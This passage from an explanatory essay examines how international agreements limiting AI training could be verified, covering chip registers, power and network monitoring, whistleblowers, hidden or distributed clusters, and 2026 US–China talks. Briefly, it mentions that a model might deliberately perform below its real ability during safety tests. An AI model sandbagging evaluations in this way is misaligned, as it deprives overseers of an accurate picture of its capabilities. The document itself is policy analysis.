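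Taps on the cables between chips would reveal more, but the fastest connections are often built into the same package as the chips, so tapping them would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware. The 2026 conference paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* instead proposes recording traffic on the links between a data centre and the outside world, which are far fewer than its chips. Inspectors could compare the recordings with the operator's declarations, but the method would not help them find undeclared clusters.

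Some agreements might require safety tests of a model, and inspectors would have to know that the tested model was the one in use. A chip can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if any of the model's parameters change, and sign it during the test and afterwards. Confidential computing can also let a chip run a test without showing the model to the inspectors or the test questions to the developer. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic.

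Scher and Thiergart think the problem of matching the models is nearly solved in theory for basic tests, although existing chips may not be secure enough. They are less confident about the tests themselves, because a developer could make a model perform below its real ability, and a model might also do this on its own.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. If 300 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95 per cent. With 30 people, it would be 26 per cent.

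In reality, those chances would not be independent, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors meet employees regularly in person, so that informants would not expose themselves by asking for a meeting. Scher and Thiergart propose offering asylum to whistleblowers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, adds sting operations against people who trade in unregistered chips.

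These methods need no new technology, so they are the obvious place to start. They may become less reliable as AI takes over more of the research and engineering, because fewer people would know what a data centre is doing. Technicians would still have to build and maintain the site, but they might not know what its chips were computing.

### A network, step by step

A network could begin with people and inspections and add the harder technology later. The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024.

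| Part of the network | Purpose | Feasibility | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and sites | Shows who owns each chip and where it is | High | Under 1 year |
| Physical counts | Test whether the register is correct | High | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower schemes and interviews | Bring hidden or forbidden work to light | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Make large training runs impractical | High | Under 1 year |
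| Jointly guarded entrances | Stop unrecorded movement of chips | High | Under 2 years |
| Power and network readings compared with approved work | Flag a change in what the chips do | High | Under 2 years |
| Shared data centre for repeating work | Tests the operator's records | Medium | 1–5 years |
| FlexHEG devices | Record or restrict each chip's work | Medium | 2–5 years |

The lead times depend on somebody doing the research. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) still described the technical methods for monitoring known chips as unfinished.

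First, each state would declare its chips, and inspectors would count samples of them. The inspectors would then install meters on each site's power supply and recorders on its outside links, and later add secured devices to the chips. The meters would send signed readings to a central office. Sensitive records would stay at the site until inspectors selected some to send to the shared data centre.

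An example shows how precise the accounting would have to be. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose inspectors can explain 95 per cent of them, which leaves 3.6 million. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the unexplained hours are enough for

3.6 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ operations

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification. Four of them limit the size of a training run, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Under a limit of 10²⁵, the operator could complete a forbidden run in two months without exceeding the unexplained share, while under a limit of 10²⁷ it would take 16 years. Equipment that is adequate for a treaty with the higher limit could therefore be nearly useless for one with the lower limit.

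The last part of the network would be challenge inspections of undeclared buildings. A government could request one based on satellite images, electricity records or an informant's report. Inspectors would have to arrive much faster than under the CTBT, where they may take six days. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so a few lorries could remove 1,000 chips overnight. The empty server room would retain only its cables and cooling equipment, with no trace of what the chips computed, whereas the cavity left by a nuclear test stays radioactive for decades.

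### How small a cluster could inspectors find?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden clusters is the part of verification most likely to fail. They estimate the cluster size at which each method stops working, rather than a probability of detection. The table combines their site descriptions with the time each cluster would need for a forbidden run, assuming the same speed per chip as above.

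| H100 chips or equivalent | Power | What gives the site away | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Large cooling plant and power supply | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers on an unusually small building | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Little, since hospitals and supermarkets use similar cooling | 10 months | 79 years |
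| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Practically nothing, as it fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years | 790 years |

The closest thing to a published detection rate comes from an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and the owners of these sites had not tried to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection if a state disguised the cooling equipment or put it underground, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

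Electricity records are also ambiguous. Many factories draw 10 MW day and night, as do some of the 137 cryptocurrency mines the US government has identified in the United States.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could secretly train a large model on the seabed and whether heat, sound or images would reveal it. According to the paper, it is unclear whether this could be done at scale, and earlier research on detection is inadequate. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build such a site, so a state that hired one would create more potential informants.

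Counting chips gives a rough upper limit on what a state could hide. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Epoch AI's data, researchers traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which would still be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips.

### Training spread over many sites

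A state could also divide a large run among many small clusters. Scher and Thiergart describe 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centres of 5,000 each. Each site would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which puts it below the size at which Clymer's classifier worked. Scher and Thiergart think a government could easily afford this, even if the lost efficiency made the run cost 30 per cent more than at a single site.

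Google has trained its Gemini models across several data centres, using its own very fast connections. A covert project would have to manage with slower links or find an excuse for large flows of data between its sites. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected training across sites to become practical at large scale, though the evidence that it works over slow links came mostly from small experiments.

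Splitting a run across several sites makes each site smaller, which hides the run from satellites and power records more easily than from a register of chips. The state would still need 100,000 unregistered chips and people to run 20 sites. Inspectors could monitor every new chip from the factory onwards, because only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one company makes the most advanced lithography machines. The main danger would then be chips that a state had hidden before the agreement began. Those would become less useful as they failed or newer chips overtook them, unless better algorithms made up for their age.

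### False alarms and missed violations

Monitoring electricity use could produce false alarms. If a site used 20 per cent more electricity than its declared work required, the operator might be hiding a training run, but inefficient software or a badly adjusted cooling system could also explain the excess. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of sites each day would produce ten false alarms a day in a network of 1,000 sites. Inspectors would soon have to ignore most of them or accept a less sensitive detector.

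Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then investigating, and only later demanding more access or a temporary shutdown. Even a one-day shutdown of 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million if an hour on one chip is worth $2. A company would also suspect that a rival government had raised the alarm to slow it down.

Monitors might miss a violation if a state trained a model at 20 unregistered sites while every declared site looked normal. Other governments might learn of it only when the state used the model, perhaps in a cyberattack, or when somebody talked. By then the state could have copied the finished model, so closing the data centres would not undo the violation. Seismologists can search old recordings for an explosion they missed, as Kitov did with data from 2020, but a hidden cluster would probably leave no recording to search.

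### What states would have to agree on

States disagree about what counts as a nuclear explosion only at very low yields, but they have not agreed on what to forbid in AI. A limit on the number of operations used in training is easy to state but only a rough substitute for a limit on danger, because a large run may be harmless and a little extra training may make an existing model dangerous. Scher and Thiergart use such a limit to compare verification methods but do not expect it to remain sufficient.

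A kiloton is always the same amount of energy, but a fixed amount of computing can produce a more capable model as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that developers need only about a third as much computing each year to reach the same ability. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. Inspectors could easily find today's training run, but the one four years later would be hard to tell from a supermarket by its power use. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so the power needed would fall even faster than the number of chips.

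States could lower the limit regularly, but inspectors would then have to monitor more and more ordinary computing. Baker and colleagues accept that no network could hold back a given ability indefinitely, but they think one could monitor the most advanced models long enough for states to prepare defences against them.

The first declarations would have to be nearly complete, because tracking new chips does not reveal old ones. States would also have to open sites that contain trade and military secrets to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI chips out of sensitive military bases so that inspectors don't need to enter them. If governments put their most important AI projects in such bases, inspections would become much harder to negotiate.

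A trusted analyst may be harder to find for AI than for nuclear tests. States that distrust the CTBTO can analyse the raw seismic data themselves, but nobody could share a company's model and code with every government. Most governments would receive only a short answer from the shared data centre and would have to trust whoever ran the test. An international agency might seem more neutral than a rival power, but it would take longer to set up and would lack the large states' intelligence.

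Finally, members need a way to respond to violations. Sanctions and limits on chip exports are possible, and some designs would let a regulator disable chips remotely. Remote shutdown would make enforcement quick but also give a hostile government or a hacker a way to cripple another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such action.

### Optimists, sceptics and the talks of 2026

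Scher and Thiergart think states could verify many agreements even at short notice, because physical access can replace much of the missing technology. This seems right for large, declared data centres, but it depends on governments accepting access that they have little reason to offer today. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that monitoring known chips will remain feasible, but that finding hidden ones will become intractable as the limit falls. Their view is more convincing for a low limit, while Scher and Thiergart's is more convincing for a limit that only very large clusters can reach.

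The political doubts are more immediate. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland where the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap whenever the United States proposes limiting a capability. The two governments nevertheless agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

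The United States and China went a little further after a summit in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' announcements, which include a regular dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions inspections, a register of chips or a limit on training. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Exchanging methods would not let either country check the other's models.

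The incident channel would depend on each government reporting its own problems. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. He expects they would also need technical staff. Such staff could gain experience that a later verification agency would need. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

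Researchers can start on the parts of a network that take longest to develop before a treaty exists. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and expected another $2–10 million for chip-based methods after a funding announcement in 2025. Together, that is at most $14.1 million, about a tenth of the CTBTO's annual budget.
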